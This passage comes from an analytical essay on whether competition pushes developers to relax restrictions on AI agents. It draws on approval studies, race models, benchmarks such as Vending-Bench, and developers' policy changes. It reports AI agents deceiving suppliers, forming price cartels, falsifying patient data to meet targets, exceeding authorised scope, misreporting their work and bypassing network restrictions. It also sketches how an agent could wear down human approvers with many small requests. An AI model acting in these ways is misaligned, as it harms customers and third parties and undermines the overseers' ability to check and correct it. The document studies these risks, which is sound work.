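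For the clinic, these results favour a few substantial proposals, such as a one-page case for Saturday opening, over a stream of small requests, such as two thousand reminders awaiting a click. Users often rejected plans, which resemble the proposals, but let through commands, which resemble the requests.

### Handing the approval to another AI

Anthropic's solution is to automate most approvals. In auto mode, the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

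The classifier blocked 89% of the commands in the tester study, and its accuracy didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more proposed code changes. This hints that people get less done when they face constant requests for permission, though those who switched may have been more productive to begin with.

An automated reviewer isn't neutral just because it is tireless. Bergemann and colleagues study a monitor that can see an agent's bias but has a bias of its own. The monitor may have the power to accept or refuse the agent's free choice, with refusal leading to the fixed action at 0.5. It may instead set the range of permitted actions, or set the agent's rewards. If the monitor prefers messages that are 0.1 too urgent, their formulas give these average losses for the principal:

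| What the monitor controls | Agent has no bias | Agent has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 0 | 0.090 |
| The range of permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| The agent's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that can only say yes or no approves the biased agent, because by this monitor's standard the agent is off by only 0.2. A monitor that controls rewards corrects the biased agent almost completely, but it also pulls an unbiased agent 0.1 away from the right answer. With these numbers, the yes-or-no monitor is best if the chance of facing the biased agent is below about 9%, and the monitor that controls rewards is best if the chance is above about 12%. The principal has to judge how far to trust the monitor as well as the agent.

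Bergemann and colleagues also construct a set of reward schemes that makes even a biased monitor choose what the principal wants, provided the monitor's bias has a known limit. If the monitor misreports the agent's bias, the scheme gives the agent an incentive to take an extreme action that the monitor would strongly dislike. This works in theory, but few clinics would want a safety system that relies on the threat of an extremely wrong message.

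### Influence over the person who approves

The agent that asks for permission usually also makes the case for granting it. If its reward depends on approval, it can raise that reward by using the request to influence the manager's beliefs, which restores the control incentive that the restriction was meant to remove. The manager may struggle to resist this influence, since Hackenburg and colleagues found an AI more persuasive than elite human debaters.

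The agent wouldn't have to lie to get permission. In the tester study, people refused the dangerous command least often after many earlier requests. An agent that learned this pattern could make 50 harmless requests before the important one. It could also split a large change into steps that each look too minor to refuse, or send its request when the one sceptical manager is on holiday.

As with the purchasing agent, one remedy is to reward accurate forecasts instead of approval. The managers could try Saturday opening for two months and then score the agent's prediction. To score its prediction for a proposal they reject, they would need other evidence, such as a survey of patients who missed weekday appointments. Otherwise the agent could earn the reward only on accepted proposals, so it would again gain by persuading them.

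The managers can also control how requests reach them. They might limit the length of each proposal, ask for the best reason against it, and have software rather than the agent decide the order of requests. Another person or a separate AI could check the figures first. These steps take time, so the clinic should save them for decisions like opening hours, where a bad approval would be hard to undo.

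## Whether competition rewards less restricted agents

Reviewing proposals, checking claims and forbidding frightening messages take time or reduce the clinic's bookings. A nearby clinic that skips these steps will have better attendance figures, at least for a while, and the vendor that sold it a less restricted agent can show those figures to other clinics. Developers might then relax the restriction one after another, even if each of them would rather keep it.

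### The argument and where it can fail

Suppose two vendors sell booking agents, one restricted and one unrestricted. In the invented figures used earlier, the unrestricted agent lowers the monthly count of missed appointments by 65 and the restricted one by only 20, although the difference in real value is just 5. The argument that developers will relax the restriction has four premises. If any of them is false, the pressure on developers weakens or disappears.

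| Premise | If it is false |
|---|---|
| The restriction lowers results that buyers can see | The restricted agent sells just as well, so nobody gains by relaxing |
| Buyers choose on those results | A developer can advertise its agent's good conduct and charge for it |
| The harm falls on other people, or comes late | The buyer or the developer soon pays for the harm and has its own reason to prevent it |
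| No rule binds all developers | The restriction may still be costly, but it puts no developer at a disadvantage |

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain why the last three are more plausible for AI than for most products. If buyers can tell how safe a product is, they pay less for a dangerous one, and its maker risks lawsuits and a bad reputation. But few buyers can judge the safety of a complex AI system. They can wait to see which systems fail, though people may get hurt in the meantime. The harm also often falls on people who had no say in the purchase. When a court buys a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial, the defendants bear most of the harm. Regulators would need detailed knowledge of the technology to write good rules, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

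Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit. They do this to study the worst case, not because they believe it. Real companies also employ people who object to building harmful products.

Experiments can test whether a restriction visibly lowers results. Even if it does, a developer has to weigh the extra profit from relaxing it against the risk.

### When relaxing pays for one developer

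A developer gains by relaxing the restriction when

$$\Delta > p \cdot L$$

where $\Delta$ is the profit this adds in a year, $p$ is the chance that it leads to a costly incident, and $L$ is what the incident would cost the developer. Suppose relaxing adds $6 million and an incident would cost $80 million. At a 5% chance the expected loss is $4 million, so relaxing pays. At a 10% chance the expected loss is $8 million, so it doesn't. The developer breaks even at 7.5%.

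The loss $L$ includes only what the developer has to pay. If the incident does $200 million of harm in total, relaxing the restrictions is worthwhile overall only if the chance of the incident is below 3%. Between 3% and 7.5%, the developer expects to gain, but others' expected losses are larger than its gain. Askell and colleagues add that a company may give too little weight to catastrophes because it can't pay out more than it has. If this developer is worth $80 million, its threshold stays at 7.5% even when the possible harm is $10 billion.

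Delay also raises the threshold. If the developer would have to pay the $80 million only after five years, and it discounts future costs by 10% a year, the present cost is about $50 million. Relaxing the restrictions is then profitable if the chance of having to pay is below about 12%.

Nobody knows $p$ precisely, so the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will relax its restrictions. Suppose $p$ is actually 10% and five developers each make an honest estimate. If four estimate between 8% and 14% and the fifth estimates 6%, the fifth will relax its restrictions. Its rivals then have to decide whether to follow.

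### Adding rivals

Suppose two developers each earn $20 million a year from restricted agents. If one relaxes alone, it takes $6 million of profit from the other. If both relax, they divide the customers as before, but each now risks an $80 million loss. One developer's expected profit, in millions of dollars, is then:

| What the developer does | Rival stays restricted | Rival relaxes |
|---|---|---|
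| Stays restricted | 20 | 14 |
| Relaxes, with a 5% chance of an incident | 22 | 16 |
| Relaxes, with a 10% chance of an incident | 18 | 12 |

At a 5% chance, each developer does better by relaxing its restrictions, whatever the other does, so both relax them and end up with $16 million instead of $20 million. At a 10% chance, neither gains by relaxing them.

A rival can make even the 10% risk worth taking. If customers who leave are hard to win back, a developer that keeps the restriction while its rival relaxes it might lose $10 million instead of $6 million, leaving it with $10 million. It would do better to relax the restriction, for an expected $12 million. So each developer keeps the restriction only as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

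Askell and colleagues list trust among five factors that help companies cooperate on safety. The others are large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company whose cooperation isn't returned, small gains from exploiting a rival's cooperation, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates. A law can change several of these at once. If a $50 million fine raised the cost of an incident to $130 million, relaxing restrictions with a 5% chance of an incident would have an expected cost of $6.5 million, and neither developer would do it.

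Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make safety failures expensive for the companies themselves. They also point out that companies can agree on a level of safety and still compete on everything else.

### A model of the race

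*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a more extreme situation, in which $n$ teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, and its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

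In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth $se$ to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. It has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss:

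$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this value is greater than 1, teams choose full safety. More rivals and more enmity both make teams less careful. A higher $\mu$ makes them more careful, because capability then matters more and cutting corners on safety helps less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu = 1$, so that dropping all precautions makes up for the largest possible gap in capability, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

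| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, $e = 1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the safest case is the one in which teams know nothing about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety is its lead over the second team divided by $e$, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead of a bitter rival ($e = 1$) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.1. Public leaderboards that rank AI agents by their results may create this kind of pressure. They could also publish how each agent behaved, which might lead buyers to prefer safer agents, but the model leaves out this possibility because it has no buyers.

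Ordinary agents differ from the model in ways that have opposite effects on how careful developers are. In the model, a disaster is as bad for the winner as for anyone else, whereas an agent that frightens patients mainly harms the patients. A developer of booking agents therefore has less reason to be careful than a team in the model. But competition to sell booking agents doesn't end when one vendor takes the lead, and the second-best vendor can still make a living. Askell and colleagues note that late entrants often do better than pioneers because they can learn from them, and a weaker first-mover advantage reduces the pressure to cut corners.

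### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies competition by training models on what an audience prefers. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose between two versions of every item. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both versions. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

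After training with text feedback, the models changed as follows on items that weren't in the training data. A gain of 5 points means that the trained model won 55% of comparisons with its untrained version. GPT-4o judged which texts were misleading.

| Task | Model | Gain in wins | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
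| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading texts became more common in five of the six cases. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

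The additional false claims that GPT-4o detected can't explain most of the gains in wins. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would explain only 0.3 points of the 5.9-point gain in wins. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation explains at most 3.1 of the 7.5 points. The rest could have come from clearer writing or from exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to count. El and Zou give "high-quality materials" as an example of a phrase in this grey area. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

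Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). When El and Zou repeated the training with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, training again made the models win more often, and misleading sales pitches and populist campaign statements still increased. But false claims in election messages didn't rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

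Neither of El and Zou's training methods penalised false claims, so the results don't show how much popularity an honest competitor would have to give up. A further experiment could test this by discarding every winning text that the judge marked as misleading and training on the rest. Only a small share of the sales pitches were misleading, so this would remove few training examples, and the honest model might keep most of the gain in popularity.

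Competition can also worsen an agent's conduct without any training. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes an experiment in which four GPT-4 agents wrote tweets in the style of different news organisations. After each round, GPT-3.5 picked the most engaging tweet, and all four agents saw it before writing again. Their tweets became more engaging and more toxic. In a related experiment, a single agent saw its own earlier tweets, and explicitly instructing it to avoid toxicity didn't prevent the effect.

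### Targets that honest work can't reach

Researchers studied the conflict between rewards and good conduct before companies used agents widely. The 2023 MACHIAVELLI benchmark has 134 text adventures in which an agent earns points for achievements. Pan reports that agents trained only for points behaved less ethically than agents that chose at random. Adding an artificial conscience to the trained agents, or telling language models to behave ethically, reduced the harm, and some of these methods had little effect on points.

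This comes closer to giving an honest agent a fair chance than El and Zou's experiment did, but the games' writers had built moral dilemmas into them. In one game, an agent could earn an achievement only by killing the character Renfrew. An ethical agent necessarily loses those points, and that loss is not evidence of how often real businesses face such a choice.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, put more recent models into 40 simulated jobs. In each job, the agent has a performance target, rules to follow and a way to cheat. One agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 eligible people. But the database contains only 30 eligible patients, plus 25 whose test result is 10.5, just above the limit of 10. MiniMax-M2.7 decided without any evidence that the 25 results were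 probably "data entry errors" and replaced them with lower numbers.

Each job came in two versions. One demanded that the agent reach the target, while the other only made clear that reaching it mattered. In a version updated in 2026, Li and colleagues tested 12 models and had four language models judge whether each had deliberately broken a rule. The results for five of them were:

| Model | Broke rules when the target only mattered | Broke rules when told to reach it |
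|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own actions, seven of the eleven that had broken rules judged at least 82% of their violations unethical. Models broke rules in 66.7% of runs when checking statistics for a journal article, but in 4.5% when doing very similar work on a grant application.

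These agents improved their scores purely by breaking rules, because Li and colleagues designed the jobs so that honest work would often miss the target. The honest recruiter can invite only 30 people. A hospital that sees only the totals will prefer the agent that invited 55, although it has put 25 unsuitable patients at risk and probably spoiled the trial. This kind of cheating therefore gives an agent an advantage only when buyers don't check, since a hospital that checks the records will prefer the honest agent.

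If competition were steadily making agents less scrupulous, newer models should break rules more often than older ones. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors from 2025. The rate of violations rose in four families and fell in five. Only two changes were too large to be plausibly due to chance, and both were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT. A newer model can therefore break rules more often than its predecessor, but there was no general decline across the families. The comparison can't show whether competition caused the increases. The jobs were also artificial, and no human checked the judges' decisions.

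### Profit and conduct in a vending business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, measures both profit and conduct in simulated businesses. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested whether an agent could keep running a vending machine sensibly over a long period. The later version lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. In Arena, the competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

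Several of the most profitable agents have behaved badly. Futurism reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, and that Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel in Arena. In the summer, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on a simulated San Francisco street and had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

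In that competition, all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). If customers buy 90 bottles a day and the three agents share the sales equally at $2.15, each earns $19.50 a day. An agent that takes all the customers at $2.14 earns $57.60 a day until the others respond. Still, Sol didn't finish with the highest balance.

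Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Claude models have repeatedly made the most money and colluded, deceived and refused refunds the most. It adds that misconduct is more pronounced in Arena than when an agent works alone. The models knew they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently with real customers, although nobody can rely on that.

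Other results don't fit the idea that misconduct explains the profits. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The article relies on a post by Sam Altman, who has an interest in the result as head of OpenAI, but he was citing Andon Labs. A summary in Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* likewise says that misconduct didn't produce better outcomes.

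The same model, Opus 4.7, never broke a rule in Li and colleagues' simulated jobs, while GPT-5.5 broke one in about a fifth of runs. A buyer comparing the models on conduct would have reached opposite conclusions from the two tests. A good record in one kind of work may not carry over to another, which makes it harder for a developer to earn a reputation for honest agents.

The next two Claude models tested changed in opposite directions. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than its predecessors and that testers found no cases of the earlier deception, but it also made less money. Some of the lost profit may reflect a general weakness at such tasks rather than its greater honesty, because Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test of drawing floor plans from photographs that doesn't involve dealing with suppliers.

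Claude Fable 5 then returned to the old tactics. It lied to a supplier, saying that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* adds that the model formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Distill Intelligence's summary, apparently describing the same model, says that it underperformed.

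All of these comparisons are between models that differ in skill as well as honesty. A better test would run the same model twice, once with and once without a rule against lying and price-fixing, and give both versions the same training and practice. The difference in their final balances would measure how much the restriction lowered the score.

For now, an agent's skill probably affects its earnings more than its honesty does. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year of Vending-Bench 2, roughly eight times what Opus 4.6 made. In a newer benchmark, *AutoVend* (2026), a single agent manages 20 machines with a shared warehouse and a charge for every restocking visit. Four of the five language models tested did worse than a simple fixed-rule program for managing stock. A developer whose agent can't yet beat such a program has more to gain by improving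 its stock management than by letting it lie.

That may change as agents become more skilled. The vending misconduct also harms different people than the falsified trial does. A hospital that discovers the false test results will want to get rid of the agent responsible, but a cartel, a refused refund or a successful bluff makes money for the machine's owner at someone else's expense. The owner could know exactly what the agent had done and still prefer that agent, so better information for buyers of agents wouldn't remove the pressure to relax the restriction.

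### When other agents punish cheating

The people an agent cheats may stop dealing with it, which reduces what it gains. A team at Google DeepMind studied this in Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, report that agents cooperated better when they could negotiate, and that punishing broken promises helped keep them honest. According to Nature Asia, the negotiating agents outperformed agents that couldn't negotiate. Punishment sharply reduced the advantage of agents that broke agreements, and communication stayed mostly honest even in conditions that had at first favoured breaking agreements.

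The Diplomacy agents could see when another player had cheated, because the game reveals every player's moves at the end of each turn. A supplier often can't tell whether a vending agent is lying about a rival's lower quote. Suppose such a lie saves the agent $50 once, while a good relationship with the supplier is worth $10 a week. If the supplier always finds out and ends the relationship, lying pays only when fewer than five weeks remain. If it finds out one time in ten, lying pays on average whenever fewer than 50 weeks remain, which is nearly the whole simulated year.

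Shoppers are in a weaker position than suppliers, because each buys rarely and few share what they learn. AI agents that buy for them could help, since an agent that remembers last week's prices won't believe that an offer ends tonight. But El and Zou, who trained sales agents on simulated buyers, expect developers to do the same, so sales agents may learn which claims buying agents fail to check.

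Punishment also helps agents keep agreements that ought to fail. If Opus 5 and Kimi K3 had reliably punished Sol for selling at $2.14, the three might have held the price at $2.15 all year, at their customers' expense. So even agents that keep their promises to one another need a rule against fixing prices.

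## What developers have done under competition

Since 2025, the companies building the most capable models have loosened some of their safety commitments, and one of them named its rivals as a reason. They have also paused training and cancelled a launch. Most of these decisions concern catastrophic risks or the company as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about restrictions on an agent's incentives. For example, none of the policies below would settle whether a booking agent may frighten patients. But a developer that gives up one precaution because of its rivals might give up another for the same reason.

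### OpenAI on persuasion and on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and guards against them. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it covers. A capability now qualifies only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must also be measurable, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. It kept other limits, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying.

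According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's change made mandatory testing for disinformation risks voluntary. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds OpenAI's reasoning unpersuasive. The harm threshold suits weapons better than persuasion, whose harm usually consists of many small cases. An agent could slightly mislead a million patients without coming near the threshold. But OpenAI didn't cite competition as a reason for the change, so the evidence that rivals drove it is weak.

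Under another clause in the framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on some scale, and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards at 3. The clause would let OpenAI lower its safeguards to just above 3. The rival couldn't use the same clause to go lower, because it would have to stay above OpenAI. The clause therefore keeps two developers from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it lets the others lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer.

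### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026. The earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that Anthropic can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

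Anthropic's main reason is close to the race argument in the previous section. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

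In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. It also said that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. For example, a RAND report judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

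Two of these reasons, ambiguous tests and unachievable security, have little to do with competition, since they would trouble even a developer with no rivals. Anthropic also says that the safeguards already in force came at a reasonable cost, and that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, has not yet arisen. So it gave up a promise about future safeguards because of what it expected rivals to do, before it had lost anything by keeping it.

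Anthropic still commits to delaying its models in some situations. The last row below is an inference from what the policy leaves out.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads in highly capable models | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
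| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

The first commitment resembles the behaviour of the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is only as careful as its lead allows. Competition puts the most pressure on safety in the situation described in the last row. Anthropic partly addressed that situation in April 2026 by adding that it might also pause in other cases. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, says that the company would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves open a decision that the old policy had settled in advance.

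The change may also make cooperation harder, because a rival that doubts Anthropic's promises has less reason to keep its own. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard such commitments from any developer as worthless.

### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra bears more directly on what agents may do. The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex in October 2026, but cancelled the launch in late September because of its own test results. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account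 of what it had done.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, wrote better, handled complex jobs by itself and showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off", and that it is still difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

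Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 100 of its tasks. In 70 of them, its instructions allow it to work around the obstacle, and in the other 30 it ought to ask first. An agent that always stops leaves 70 tasks unfinished unnecessarily, while one that always continues finishes those 70 but exceeds its authority in the other 30. Training that only makes the agent more or less persistent trades one kind of error for the other. An agent that could tell the two situations apart would avoid both, so part of the capability cost comes from poor judgement about the scope of its authority and could shrink as that judgement improves.

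OpenAI appears to be trying to improve its models' behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will look for the cause of the deception, use training that rewards the correct behaviour, and build later GPT-6 models on the same base model. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in October the company reorganised its Model Spec around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, and acknowledged that current models don't yet fully reflect them.

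The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would have hurt OpenAI's own customers. A clinic can't check its agent's work if the agent misreports it, and may be held responsible if the agent sends patients' names to an outside service. A frightening message or a false sales deadline mainly harms people other than the customer. The decision is therefore better evidence that developers will keep agents within scope than that they will limit how agents persuade people.

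### What caution cost OpenAI

OpenAI tightened several other limits after July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed requiring developers to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its most capable models now train without live internet access, and that it monitors all internal uses in which they have tools. A new system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks every request to the models it covers until it is working again, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

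These measures take computing power and time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing. If that means each job needs 20% more computing, the same machines can do only about 83% as much work. In September, a model in training bypassed its network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, its second pause in three months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI says the new requirements slow its releases.

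InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The article does not quantify the disadvantage. It also reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which Anthropic says was unrelated to any safety incident. A rival that is also slowing down has less opportunity to gain ground while OpenAI pauses.

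The release of GPT-6.2 Astra allows a rough check on whether rivals gained from the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new model as the company's model for the hardest projects. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports OpenAI's claim that it scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional assignments. That puts the older GPT-6 Astra about 0.3 points ahead of the Claude model, so by OpenAI's numbers, the cancellation didn't let Anthropic overtake OpenAI on this test.

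This result comes from one benchmark, reported by the company with the most to gain from it. It doesn't measure how many customers bought a rival's agent while they waited, or how much GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned. A higher score also doesn't mean that the new model stays within scope better than the one OpenAI cancelled.

### Restrictions that nobody announces

OpenAI had a launch date for GPT-6.1 Astra, and a cancelled launch is harder to hide than a restriction dropped during development. If a developer tried a training method that removes its agent's reward for frightening people, found that the agent booked fewer appointments, and abandoned the method, customers would see only the finished agent. Companies rarely publish the restrictions they considered and dropped, so a count of public decisions could make developers look more careful than they are. It could also miss unannounced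 improvements, such as a better reward for asking permission.

Anthropic disclosed one option it had rejected, which was to define its future safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy. It also logs changes to its policy. In July 2026, for example, it stopped promising to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance and promised to share them with at least 200 employees instead. But the log covers only the written policy, not what the company rewards its models for.

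The public decisions also can't show what developers would have done without rivals. Anthropic might have dropped its promise to pause because of the ambiguous tests alone. OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 Astra if the Hugging Face incident hadn't put it under scrutiny.

### What customers can enforce

Customers can keep a restriction in place if they notice when an agent breaks it. Suppose a clinic is choosing between two agents and tries each for a month on 500 tasks. The cautious agent gives up too early on one task in 20, so the clinic sees about 25 failures. The persistent agent finishes everything but exceeds its authority in one task out of 2,000. There is about a 78% chance that this never happens during the trial, in which case the clinic sees nothing wrong and buys the persistent agent.

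Both agents would harm the clinic when they fail, but the clinic can judge only the failure that happens often. A developer can run many more tests than any customer, so OpenAI could find a problem before release that most buyers would have missed for months. Customers could ask for such results before signing a contract, but they have less reason to ask how an agent treats other people. The vending machine's owner in the previous section, for example, profits from its cartel.

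### Liability and outside inspection

Liability can protect those other people by making the developer pay for harm to them, which makes relaxing a restriction less profitable. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. The effect of these cases on other developers will depend partly on what the courts decide.

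Auditors can look for problems earlier than lawsuits, which mostly deal with harm that has already become visible. OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests. The evaluators may see training data, source code and unfinished versions of models, depending on the evaluation.

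An auditor with that kind of access could check whether training rewards an agent for influencing people or avoiding checks, which customers cannot see. But OpenAI chose these evaluators and agreed with them on what they would examine. An audit of whether models deceive their developer also may not show whether they mislead a clinic's patients.

### What the law covers

Most of the new AI laws require developers to describe how they manage risk but let them decide how their agents behave. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet two such requirements, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

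| Measure | What it asks for | Does it reach an agent's conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | A framework for managing catastrophic risks | Only through what the developer promises |
| EU code of practice | A safety and security framework, with a public summary | Only through what the developer promises |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Independent assessment of safety controls, by voluntary agreement | Only through what assessors find |
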